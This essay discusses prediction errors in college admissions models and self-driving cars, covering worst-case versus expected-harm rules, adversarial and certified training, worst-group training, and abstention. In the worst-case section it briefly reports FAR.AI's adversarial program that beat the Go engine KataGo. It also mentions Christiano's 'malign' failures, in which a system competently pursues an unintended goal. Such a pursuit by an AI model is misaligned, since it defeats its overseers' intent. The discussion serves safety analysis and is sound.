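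At less selective universities, the pattern can reverse. Joyce, Afrouzi Khosroshahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System* that high-school GPA was the dominant predictor of success. An increase of one standard deviation in high-school GPA was four to six times as predictive of graduating within six years as the same increase in SAT scores. Leaving out test scores reduced the accuracy of their forecasts for 2020–2024 relatively little. Graduation is a different outcome from first-year GPA, but a college that buys a model built on another college's students should check that the model relies on information that predicts success among its own students.

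### What a college can promise applicants

No method can guarantee a small error for every student, because students with identical applications can earn very different grades. A college can put a range around each prediction that will contain the actual GPA for most students, but the range will be wide. With the figures above, the 95% range for a prediction of 3.2 is about 2.4 to 4.0.

A college can make much firmer promises about the model itself, because nothing that happens to a student later can break them. It may be able to prove that better school grades never lower a prediction, whatever else is in the file. It could also promise that correcting an SAT score by 10 points never changes the predicted GPA by more than 0.02, or that moving house during senior year never changes it.

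Such rules may reduce accuracy somewhat, for example if perfect grades come mostly from schools that grade generously. But an admissions office would find it hard to defend a model that penalized an applicant for earning an A.

### Nobody sees the grades of rejected applicants

A college never learns what GPA a rejected applicant would have earned there, so it can't measure the model's error for most of the people the model affects.

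A model's mean error over all applicants can be much larger than its mean error over enrolled students. Suppose a college enrolls a fifth of its applicants, and its model's mean error for those students is 0.3 grade points. The model predicted a GPA of 2.5 for each of the other applicants. They could have earned anything from 0 to 4.0, so the error for each could be anything from 0 to 2.5. The mean error over all applicants could then be anywhere from 0.06 to 2.06. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the applicants who didn't enroll would have done.

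The missing grades also make corrections to the model one-sided. If it overrates applicants from a certain high school, the college admits them, sees their low grades and can correct the next version. If it underrates them, the college rejects them and gets no evidence of the mistake, which can then continue for years.

*Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) uses simulations to show that studying only admitted students can make a useful input look harmful. In a simple example, applicants have a test rating t and a school-grade rating g, each from 1 to 5, and their college GPA will be 2 + 0.2 × (t + g). Each extra point on the test goes with a GPA 0.2 higher. The college gives the test too much weight and admits everyone for whom 2t + g is at least 12. Among those who only just get in, an applicant with t = 5 has g = 2 and will earn a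 3.4, while one with t = 4 has g = 4 and will earn a 3.6. A model trained on such students without their school-grade ratings would learn to predict lower GPAs for students with higher test ratings.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own data. An applicant who got into one of these colleges with a low test score must have had other strengths. If those strengths also raise college grades, the data understate the value of the test. The researchers argue that their comparison between test scores and school grades would still hold if those strengths were related to both in the same way.

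A college can learn about the applicants its model would reject by admitting a few of them at random. If it admitted 30 and none beat their predicted GPA by more than one point, the rule of three would put the rate of such mistakes in that group at no more than about 10%. But each of the 30 would take a place from someone with a higher prediction, and some of them might struggle. The grades that rejected applicants earn at other colleges are only a partial substitute, because courses and grading standards differ.

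### Fixed places and close comparisons

A self-driving car can slow down when it may have detected a pedestrian, but a college with 1,000 places can't admit everyone it is unsure about. If it overrates one applicant, it may have to reject another who would have done better.

A college that fills its places from the top depends on how applicants rank, so it admits the same people even if a model underestimates everyone by 0.3. But if each prediction can be off by up to e in either direction, the college can be sure that one applicant will do better than another only when their predictions differ by more than 2e. In practice, most comparisons near the cutoff are much closer than that. If two applicants' predictions differ by 0.2, and the errors are independent and as large as those in the Ivy-Plus data, the applicant with the higher prediction will earn the higher GPA only about 63% of the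 time.

Better predictions can change the quality of an entering class surprisingly little. *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 13,000 applications to a master's program in public policy. Scores on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, substantially improved predictions of first-year grades. But the researchers estimate that if the program used the scores, it would admit students whose grades average only 0.03 points higher. Many decisions would be the same either way, and the rest would often be choices between similarly qualified applicants.

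The figure of 0.03 is an average over the whole class, but when an applicant's admission depends on the test score, the choice of model determines whether she is admitted.

### Applicants respond to the model

Applicants can change what they submit once they know or guess what a model rewards. For example, they can withhold an optional test score. In the Ivy-Plus data, students who had not submitted a score earned about the same first-year grades as students with an SAT score of roughly 1300. A model trained on these data would treat a missing score like a 1300, so applicants would do better to submit a score only if it was higher than that.

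If everyone did this, the applicants who withheld their scores would all have scored below 1300, and the model would overestimate their grades. After retraining, the model might treat a missing score like a 1200, which would give the applicant with a 1250 a reason to submit their score. Each new version of the model would change the applications that the next version is used on.

*How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) found that strong students from less advantaged backgrounds submit their scores too rarely. Reporting a score raised their chance of admission from 2.9% to 10.2%. The selective colleges studied considered an applicant's background when interpreting scores, so a score the applicant thought was low could still impress the college.

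Even if a proof shows that a higher test score never lowers a student's predicted GPA, submitting a score can still lower the prediction compared with leaving it out. A college that wants to rule this out has to include missing scores in its specification.

### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech uses AI to score application essays, not to predict GPAs. It received a record 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025. Previously, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. In the admissions cycle that opened in August 2025, Virginia Tech replaced one of the two readers with a large language model. A second person now reads the essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs*, the model only confirms the human reader's score, and people make all admissions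 decisions.

This check catches a large error when only one of the readers makes it. If a tired reader gives a 4 to an essay that deserves a 9 and the model gives it a 9, a second person will read the essay. The narrower limit also brings in a second person for smaller disagreements.

Comparing the human reader's score with the model's misses errors that both make. If both give an essay a 4, nobody rereads it. Suppose each badly underrates 2% of essays, and that when both underrate the same essay, their scores are close. If their mistakes are independent, this happens to 0.04% of essays, or about 23 in 57,622 applications with one essay each. If the model repeats half of the human reader's mistakes, the number rises to about 576. Such repetition is a real possibility if the model was trained on past human scores, because it could learn the readers' habits as well as their standards. For example,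 both might underrate an essay with an unusual style or an unfamiliar kind of life story.

The check also doesn't show whether small differences add up. If the model consistently scores one group of applicants two points too low and the human reader scores them correctly, the difference never exceeds the limit. Whether that harms anyone depends on how the university combines the scores. Virginia Tech says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness and will monitor it closely, but neither the announcement nor the FAQs give error rates. The university could look for shared mistakes by having new readers score a random sample of essays on which the model and the human reader agreed.

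### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020, England canceled its school exams because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award grades instead. The consequences were greatest for A-levels, which decide whether most applicants meet the conditions of their university offers.

Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger groups, the model used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. It took the school's results from earlier years, adjusted them for how well the current students had done in previous exams, and assigned the resulting grades in order of rank. For very small groups, it used the teachers' grades, which were usually more generous. This tended to help private schools because they more often had small classes.

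The method kept the national distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, which was one of Ofqual's aims. But a student's grade now depended on how earlier students at her school had done. If they had rarely earned top grades, an exceptional student could miss one even if her teachers were sure she would have earned it. When the results came out on August 13, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than those the teachers had submitted.

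After protests, the government reversed course on August 17 and let students keep their teachers' grades where these were higher. The share of top grades rose far above that of earlier years. Correcting the underestimates for one group of students left some popular courses with more qualified applicants than places, even though universities could still admit extra students.

Nobody can say how many students the model misgraded, because the students never took the exams. The teachers' grades were predictions too, and on average they were probably too high. But students could at least discuss a teacher's grade with someone who knew their work. Under the model, two students with equally good work could receive different grades because of their schools' past results, which neither student could control.

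### Twenty applications and no offers

Prediction errors can also hurt applicants when they use the model themselves. Adam Wespiser, a software developer, has described leading development of a tool that estimated a student's chance of admission to each college. Counselors used it to help students choose a balanced list of colleges, including "safety" schools that would probably accept them. In spring 2019, a parent called to complain. Their child had applied to 20 colleges, partly because of the tool's estimates, and none had offered a place.

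Wespiser's team had tested the model against known admissions decisions and reported its absolute error. They hadn't asked how many students its errors could harm, or how badly. Wespiser guesses that the student had something unusual in their record that the data didn't cover well, such as a change of high school or a disciplinary problem. The tool couldn't flag such a student as outside the range of cases it could handle.

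An average over single applications can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a student's list includes four safety schools, and the model predicts an 80% chance of admission at each. If the decisions were independent, all four would reject the student 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. But if a disciplinary record that the model doesn't know about lowers each chance to 20%, all four reject the student 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. The missing fact makes every prediction on the list too high, much as one patch of glare can cause errors in many consecutive video frames.

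With thousands of users, a few students would get no offers even if the tool's probabilities were perfectly accurate, so one such student doesn't prove that the tool was bad. A better test would have treated each student's whole list as one case and counted how often students ended up without a place.

### For and against predicting applicants' futures

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object to this whole kind of decision-making, which uses machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and makes decisions about them based on those predictions. They argue that developers' usual justification for these systems, their accuracy, fails because the same problems recur in many applications.

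Several objections to using predictions to make decisions about people apply directly to GPA models. Life outcomes are hard to predict, and the applicants differ from the people in the training data. Applicants often have little chance to contest a decision, and they may change their behavior in response to the model. Predicted GPA may also be a poor measure of what the college wants. A college that admits students by predicted GPA would favor those likely to choose courses with generous grading. Even with an accurate prediction, the college must still decide how to use it, because a low predicted GPA could be a reason to offer tutoring instead of a rejection.

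The main argument for using a model is that admissions officers also have to predict how applicants will do, and irreducible error limits them as much as it limits a model. A person may also be inconsistent from one file to the next. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate from US courts that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's could cut the number of people held before trial by 40% with no increase in crime. Bail and admissions are very different decisions, but the estimate shows that a model with large errors can still improve on human judgment.

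Friedman and colleagues used college grades to check whether test scores underestimate students from disadvantaged backgrounds. If they did, those students should earn better grades than others with the same scores. Their grades were no better, and in some comparisons were slightly worse. This is evidence against one kind of bias at the colleges studied, but it covers only students who enrolled and doesn't show that everyone had the same chance to prepare for the test.

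A college can also examine a model more thoroughly than it can examine a human reader, for instance by running it on every past application and changing one detail at a time. This is an advantage only if the college does this checking and lets applicants challenge the result.

The objections have less force when a model helps students who are already enrolled. In *Reliable Deep Grade Prediction with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hu and Rangwala (2019) used neural networks to predict students' grades in their next courses from their earlier college grades. For each student, they repeated the prediction many times with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and used the spread of the predictions to measure uncertainty. When the uncertainty was high, they proposed leaving the decision to a human advisor. A mistaken warning may lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary meeting, and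 the university sees the actual grade at the end of the term.

Wang and colleagues' case against admitting students on predicted GPA alone is the stronger one. The likely errors are large compared with the differences between applicants near the cutoff, and the college never finds out which rejected applicants it misjudged. There is a better case for using the prediction as one piece of evidence, but Gaebler and colleagues' results suggest that the gain may be small.

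### What is known about current use, and what the law requires

It is unclear how many US colleges use AI in admissions, or for what. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (January 2026) reported that admissions offices across the country were using AI to help read essays and review transcripts, and named Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology as examples.

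On September 7, 2026, the chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, to examine how colleges use AI in admissions and scholarship decisions. The chairman also asked how widespread this use is, how colleges check that the results are accurate and impartial, and how they deal with applicants' own use of AI. According to the letter, some colleges say AI only supplements human review, while other reports suggest that some use it, or are considering using it, to make final decisions.

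The number of applications gives colleges a reason to automate. The Common Application, a shared application platform, reported 9.4 million first-year applications in the 2025–2026 season, 5% more than the year before. According to the House letter, AI help with essays could increase the number further. Colleges may then use more AI to read essays that applicants wrote with AI, and a scoring model's accuracy on past essays would be a poor guide to its accuracy on these.

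Student Defense, an advocacy group, published a report in September 2026 that warned of bias, privacy problems and a lack of transparency. According to *Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI* (Sanchez, 2026), the report urges colleges to ask, before they adopt an AI system, what problem it is meant to solve and who will be accountable for it.

The European Union has more specific rules. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI systems that determine admission to educational institutions as high-risk. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The developer must also include the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions. A college that uses the system must disclose this to applicants and assign competent people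 to oversee the system. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no maximum error, either on average or in the worst case. A developer could apparently meet the reporting requirement by stating a mean error of 0.2 for both Model A and Model B, although the risk management rules should lead it to investigate Model B's errors of 2.1. An exemption for minor or preparatory tasks doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, as a GPA predictor almost certainly does.

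The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the start for this category to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

The EU data protection law that has applied since 2018 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to have decisions that seriously affect them made by a computer alone. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about credit scores that producing a score can count as such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A college may therefore fall under this rule if its admissions officers nearly always follow the model's prediction, even if an officer signs every rejection.

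## When the worst case should decide, and what that costs

Suppose a self-driving car at night detects something small and pale in its lane and can't identify it. Nearly all such objects are bags or cardboard, but one in 10 million is a person who has fallen. If the car keeps its speed, it will hit that person. If it slows down, it will avoid them nine times out of ten, and if it stops, it always will. Slowing costs the passengers and the drivers behind them $2 worth of time, and stopping costs $5. A death counts as $10 million of harm, so that it can be compared with the delays. All these numbers are invented.

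### Three rules for one decision

Let h(a, s) be the harm if the car takes action a in situation s, and let p(s) be the probability of that situation. The operator could choose the action with the lowest expected harm,

Σ p(s) × h(a, s),

or the one with the lowest worst possible harm,

max over s of h(a, s).

A compromise is to rule out every action whose chance of disaster exceeds a cap, and choose the lowest expected harm among the rest.

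| | Keep speed | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | $0 | $2 | $5 |
| Chance of a death | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 0 |
| Expected harm | $1.00 | $2.10 | $5.00 |
| Worst possible harm | $10,000,000 | $10,000,002 | $5 |

An operator who minimizes expected harm keeps the car at its current speed, and one who minimizes the worst possible harm stops it. An operator who caps the chance of a death at one in 50 million can't keep that speed, and slows the car because slowing has smaller drawbacks than stopping.

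In this example, the cap has the same effect as a higher price on a life. Across 100 million such objects, slowing down instead of keeping speed would save about nine lives and cost $200 million in delays, or $22 million per life. An operator who valued a life at more than that would slow down without a cap. Stopping would save one more life for another $300 million. The cap is useful when people can agree on a tolerable risk but not on the price of a life.

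The cap has to cover a stated period or number of cases. Even a cap of one death per 50 million objects would allow two deaths a year in a fleet that meets 100 million objects a year. The operator also has to estimate very small probabilities. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to do this without first finding inputs on which a system behaves badly.

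### The case for the worst case

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough for powerful machine learning systems, because a catastrophic failure could quickly cause irreversible damage. Developers need to ensure that such a system never fails catastrophically, even rarely or in unfamiliar cases. The system can still perform poorly in some cases, as long as its failures are tolerable.

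Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs poorly on something new, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues a goal nobody intended. He thought eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible, and was mainly concerned with malign ones. A detector that misses a pedestrian and a model that underrates an applicant are both benign failures in this sense. His conclusion therefore doesn't necessarily apply to cars and admissions, and each premise of the case needs to be tested separately.

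One premise is that some harms are irreversible. A road death clearly is, while a college rejection is only partly so because the applicant can study elsewhere or apply again. But irreversibility alone doesn't refute the expected-harm rule, which can count a death as a very large harm. Irreversibility matters more when a failure also destroys the chance to learn from it, as in the catastrophes Christiano had in mind. After a fatal crash, a company can still take its cars off the road and fix the fault.

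Another premise is that a rare failure may become common, because people can trigger it on purpose. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, gives an example from the board game Go in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Its researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games. KataGo's excellent record against ordinary players had not revealed this weakness.

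Far more people have a reason to raise their predicted GPA than to make a car crash. Suppose an odd combination of answers makes a model predict a 4.0, and one application in 10,000 contains it by accident. In a pool of 13,248, that is about one application. If an admissions coach publishes the trick and 2% of applicants use it, there will be about 265, and the applicants they displace will be harmed. With cars, the greater problem is that every car in a fleet can have the same fault and repeat the same error by accident.

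The remaining premise is that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. The expected-harm rule allows 100 million people to save $2 each when this causes nine extra deaths, although the people who die receive none of the savings. The premise is a strong objection to the rule when the gains are small conveniences, but a weaker one when the gains are other people's lives, as when a fleet of self-driving cars prevents more deaths than it causes. In admissions, a college with a fixed number of places must impose a loss on someone, so the premise supports giving applicants reasons and a way to appeal more than it supports any particular choice of students.

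Some traffic laws are already based on the worst case. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes stopped school buses as one of the clearest cases where the law deliberately puts child safety ahead of traffic flow. Drivers must wait even when they are almost sure that no child will cross. Few people object, because the delay is short and the possible harm is a child's death.

### The case against it

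The choice under the worst-case rule depends heavily on which possibilities someone thought to include. Suppose that once in ten billion stops, a truck hits the stationary car from behind and kills four people. This adds less than half a cent to the expected harm of stopping. But the worst harm from stopping is now just over $40 million, higher than for the other two actions, so the choice changes from stopping to keeping speed. The choices under the expected-harm rule and the cap do not change.

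The post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people often conflate several reasons for assuming that whatever can go wrong will. Commenters add that good predictions are impossible if everything about the world may be as bad as possible, so a developer has to choose which features of the world to treat that way. One suggestion is to keep regret low, where regret is the gap between a method's result and the best result available. A GPA model would then be compared with the best possible predictor, so it would not be blamed for errors caused by a student's later illness.

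Any moving car could kill someone in some imaginable case, so an operator who applied the worst-case rule to whole trips would leave every car parked. The passengers would then travel some other way, often with a human driver, and would still face risks that the operator no longer counted.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates how many lives could be lost by waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. In one scenario, cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of US miles after 40 years, and save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in 30 years. These save an estimated 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first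 scenario. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves examined, and in most it also saved more in the near term.

These results assume that cars improve faster when more people use them, and the two headline scenarios also assume that the strict standard delays sales by 20 years. Waymo instead began with limited robotaxi services and by June 2026 reported 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That is a narrower measure than RAND's, but it suggests that a company can meet a high standard well before 2040 by learning on a small scale first. It also makes any further delay to cars that meet the standard more harmful.

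Kalra thought the right safety threshold for releasing self-driving cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect. If cars were released as soon as they were slightly better, a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving company, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

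The argument has become more pressing as evidence has accumulated. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes a doctor named Slotkin, who compares the situation to a medical trial that researchers stop early because withholding the treatment has become unethical. Zipper (2026) is skeptical of the implied conclusion that regulations that slow the cars' deployment are killing people. The comparison with a trial is also imperfect because a car's software, unlike a drug, can change after testing, and an update can introduce a new fault, as happened with Waymo and school buses.

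For self-driving cars, a cap on serious harm handles these objections better than the worst-case rule does. Regulators can set the cap well below the rate for human drivers and tighten it as the fleet grows. They can also allow a limited service while evidence accumulates, rather than wait for a car that can never kill anyone.

In admissions, the worst-case rule can't rank the options, because any way of filling 1,000 places, including a lottery, could reject the 1,000 applicants who would have done best. A tired human reader can also reject a future 4.0 student, so a college that refuses to use a model because of its worst possible error would have to dismiss its readers too. The college has to compare how often the model and the readers make gross errors, and whether those errors fall repeatedly on the same kind of applicant.

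### Training a network against small changes

Engineers can also change the model so that its worst cases become milder. In adversarial training, attack software alters each training picture, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered version. In effect, it minimizes

the mean over pictures of [max over small changes of the error].

*PRBench* (2025) reports that adversarial training made a network more accurate under attack but less accurate on unaltered pictures. The tests used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With ordinary training, the network classified about 79% of unaltered pictures correctly and about 0% under attack. With a standard form of adversarial training, the figures were about 61% and 24%.

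An attack would have to be very common for this trade to improve average accuracy. If a share q of pictures is under attack, the two networks have equal accuracy when

79(1 − q) = 61(1 − q) + 24q,

which gives q = 0.43. With fewer attacks than that, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall. Someone who cares only about average error should therefore choose ordinary training unless attackers reach almost half the pictures, while someone who wants to limit the damage under attack should choose adversarial training.

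Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained networks, across four tests, with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary inputs, depending on the test.

Some of this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a setting with one reliable clue and many weak ones. For example, suppose the reliable clue gives the right answer 90% of the time, and no small change can reverse it. Each of 400 weak clues is a number that averages 0.1 toward the right answer, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak clues reduces that standard deviation to 1/√400 = 0.05, so their average points toward the right answer 97.7% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak clue by 0.2 toward the wrong answer moves the average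 to 0.1 in the wrong direction, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. A classifier that has to withstand this attack must ignore the weak clues, which limits its accuracy to 90%.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under attack rose with larger networks and more data but leveled off near 90%. This was partly because some altered pictures also fooled people, so a network's answer that was scored as wrong may not have been a mistake.

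Adversarial training also covers only the kinds of change that the attack software tries. Christiano suggested imagining that it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A day's search would then find 15 failures and a year's search only 23, while a fleet on real roads would keep encountering others. A carmaker has a further problem, because small pixel changes have little to do with overturned trucks. Giving up several points of accuracy on ordinary street scenes to resist a rare kind of sabotage could easily cause more deaths than it prevents.

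### Paying for a proof

Certified training lowers a proven limit on the error, as the method for power-grid networks did. Recent versions for image networks combine an interval limit with the error under attack:

(1 − α) × error under attack + α × interval limit on the error.

A larger α makes proofs easier but usually lowers ordinary accuracy. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the loosest bounds counterintuitively work best in training, because they change more smoothly as the weights change.

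Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a network adversarially. They then trained a second network of the same design to imitate the first one's answers, even on altered pictures, while keeping its interval limits low. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, with the last column showing the share of pictures on which a verifier proved that no allowed change could cause a mistake.

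| Allowed change per pixel value | Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps out of 255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2 steps out of 255 | Certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The "about 0%" means that the verifier proved nothing about any of the ten pictures it tried for each adversarially trained network within 1,000 seconds per picture. It doesn't mean that the networks fail on every picture.

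The certified networks were 9 to 20 points less accurate than the adversarially trained ones on unaltered pictures, and they also did worse under attack. Their advantage is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. At the smaller setting, the certified network's accuracy on these pictures is at least 65.08% whatever the attacker does within the limit, whereas the adversarially trained network's could be anywhere from roughly zero to 72.41%. That guarantee could justify the lower accuracy if an attacker has time to study the network. If not, the adversarially trained network is probably the better choice.

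### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training, or group DRO, lowers the mean error of the listed group where it is currently highest. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) found that the obvious version fails for large networks. These networks can fit their training data perfectly, so every group's training error is near zero and there is no worst group to improve. The groups' errors differ only on new data. Sagawa and Hashimoto therefore restrained the networks by strongly penalizing large weights or stopping training early. Accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

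*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares this approach with a newer one, SCER, which also discourages a network from relying on misleading clues. In the Waterbirds pictures, for example, most waterbirds appear over water, so a network may learn to recognize the background instead of the bird. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

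| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (land or water bird) | 84.1% / 69.1% | 88.8% / 78.6% | 92.1% / 91.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | 95.1% / 62.6% | 91.4% / 89.0% | 92.7% / 91.4% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 85.4% / 63.7% | 81.8% / 70.6% | 81.7% / 74.0% |
| MultiNLI (how two sentences relate) | 80.9% / 66.8% | 81.1% / 76.0% | 80.4% / 76.8% |

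Group DRO offers a much better trade-off than training against small changes. On CelebA, it lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 26.4 points. On Waterbirds, it raised both.

The gains are less secure for groups that the training data don't represent. With one group removed entirely from a set of colored digits, worst-group accuracy was 9.7% with ordinary training, 44.1% with group DRO and 59.6% with SCER. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the Waterbirds minority group, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods. A college that trains a model to work well for "rural applicants" could have the same problem if next year's rural applicants come from different schools.

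College applications are mostly tables of facts, so results on tabular data are more relevant to admissions. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested income prediction on groups defined by race and income. Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 55% and a worst-group accuracy of 8%, group DRO had 70% and 56%, and a newer method had 71% and 61%.

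Choosing a different kind of model may work as well as special training for the worst group. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight tabular data sets, testing more than 340,000 configurations. Models built from many decision trees and trained for average performance matched or beat the methods designed for the worst group. On one data set, 169,032 student records used to predict which students were at risk of a poor grade, a tree model called XGBoost was significantly better than group DRO both overall and in the worst group. Gardner and colleagues defined groups by attributes such as race and sex, so their results don't rule out large errors in groups defined partly by outcome, such as capable students from schools with weak results. Still, a college should try a tree model before anything more elaborate.

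### Letting the model decline to answer

Designers can also have a model give no answer in some cases and leave those cases to a fallback. This can reduce the model's errors without retraining, but it may not help everyone. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) cites earlier research by Jones and others, which showed that withholding answers this way can widen gaps in accuracy between groups.

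Suppose a model is right about 810 of 900 majority applicants and 60 of 100 minority applicants, and it declines to decide the 120 cases in which it is least confident. Among majority applicants, it declines 80 mistakes and 20 right answers, leaving 790 right out of 800. It is often confident in its mistakes about minority applicants, so it declines only 5 of those mistakes, along with 15 right answers, leaving 45 right out of 80. Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 95%, but minority accuracy falls from 60% to 56%.

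Octadion and colleagues measured a related problem with prediction sets. In one Waterbirds test, the sets contained the right label for 89% of all pictures but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Setting a separate threshold for each group raised worst-group coverage by up to 34.5 points without changing the model. With separate thresholds, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by at most 2.4 points, versus up to 35.8 with a shared threshold.

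But Waterbirds has only two labels, so a set that contains both is the same as no answer. A model can reach 90% coverage for a difficult group by declining to answer for many of its members. Octadion and colleagues found that once each group had its own threshold, worst-group training tended to make the difficult group's sets smaller. Separate thresholds and worst-group training can therefore complement each other.

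In admissions, irreducible error makes it hard to decide which files to refer to a person. Suppose a second reading costs $20 and the college counts a wrong decision as a harm of $2,000. If the reader would always correct the mistake, the college should refer any file with more than a 1% chance of a wrong decision. With errors as large as those in the Ivy-Plus data, it would refer every applicant whose predicted GPA is within about one point of the cutoff, which could be nearly the whole pool. But the reader often couldn't correct the mistake, because a file can't show, for example, that an applicant will fall ill next year. Referral is worth more when a person can find out something new, for instance by asking a school how it grades.

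If the model refers even 20% of 13,248 applications to staff, and each takes 20 minutes, the staff need about 880 extra hours, all for difficult files. Under that pressure, readers may replace the model's mistakes with their own. The referred applicants, often those with unusual schools or histories, may also wait longer for a decision. But a careful human reading may be what such an applicant needs, so whether referral is a burden or a benefit depends on how well the college staffs it.

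For a driving system, declining to answer means slowing down, stopping or asking a remote assistant. If 3,000 cars each need one minute of help an hour, 50 assistants are busy at any time. If a power cut makes every car ask ten times an hour, the company needs 500. Stopping may be safest for the passenger but can still harm people who never chose to ride in the car, for example by delaying an ambulance. *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) reports that driverless taxis had recently made headlines for getting in the way of first responders.

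Some officials would rather put a person in every car. Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, describes a proposed ordinance that would require paid human "safety monitors." According to Mill City Hall's podcast *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026), the city council adopted an ordinance by 7 votes to 6 on October 1, 2026. The mayor vetoed it the next day, and the council failed to override the veto on October 15. The podcast describes the ordinance as a way to protect immigrant ride-hailing drivers, so safety was not its only purpose. It would have required 3,000 monitors for 3,000 cars, each watching for a failure that might not occur in years of work. The operator in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had the same job and looked up too late.
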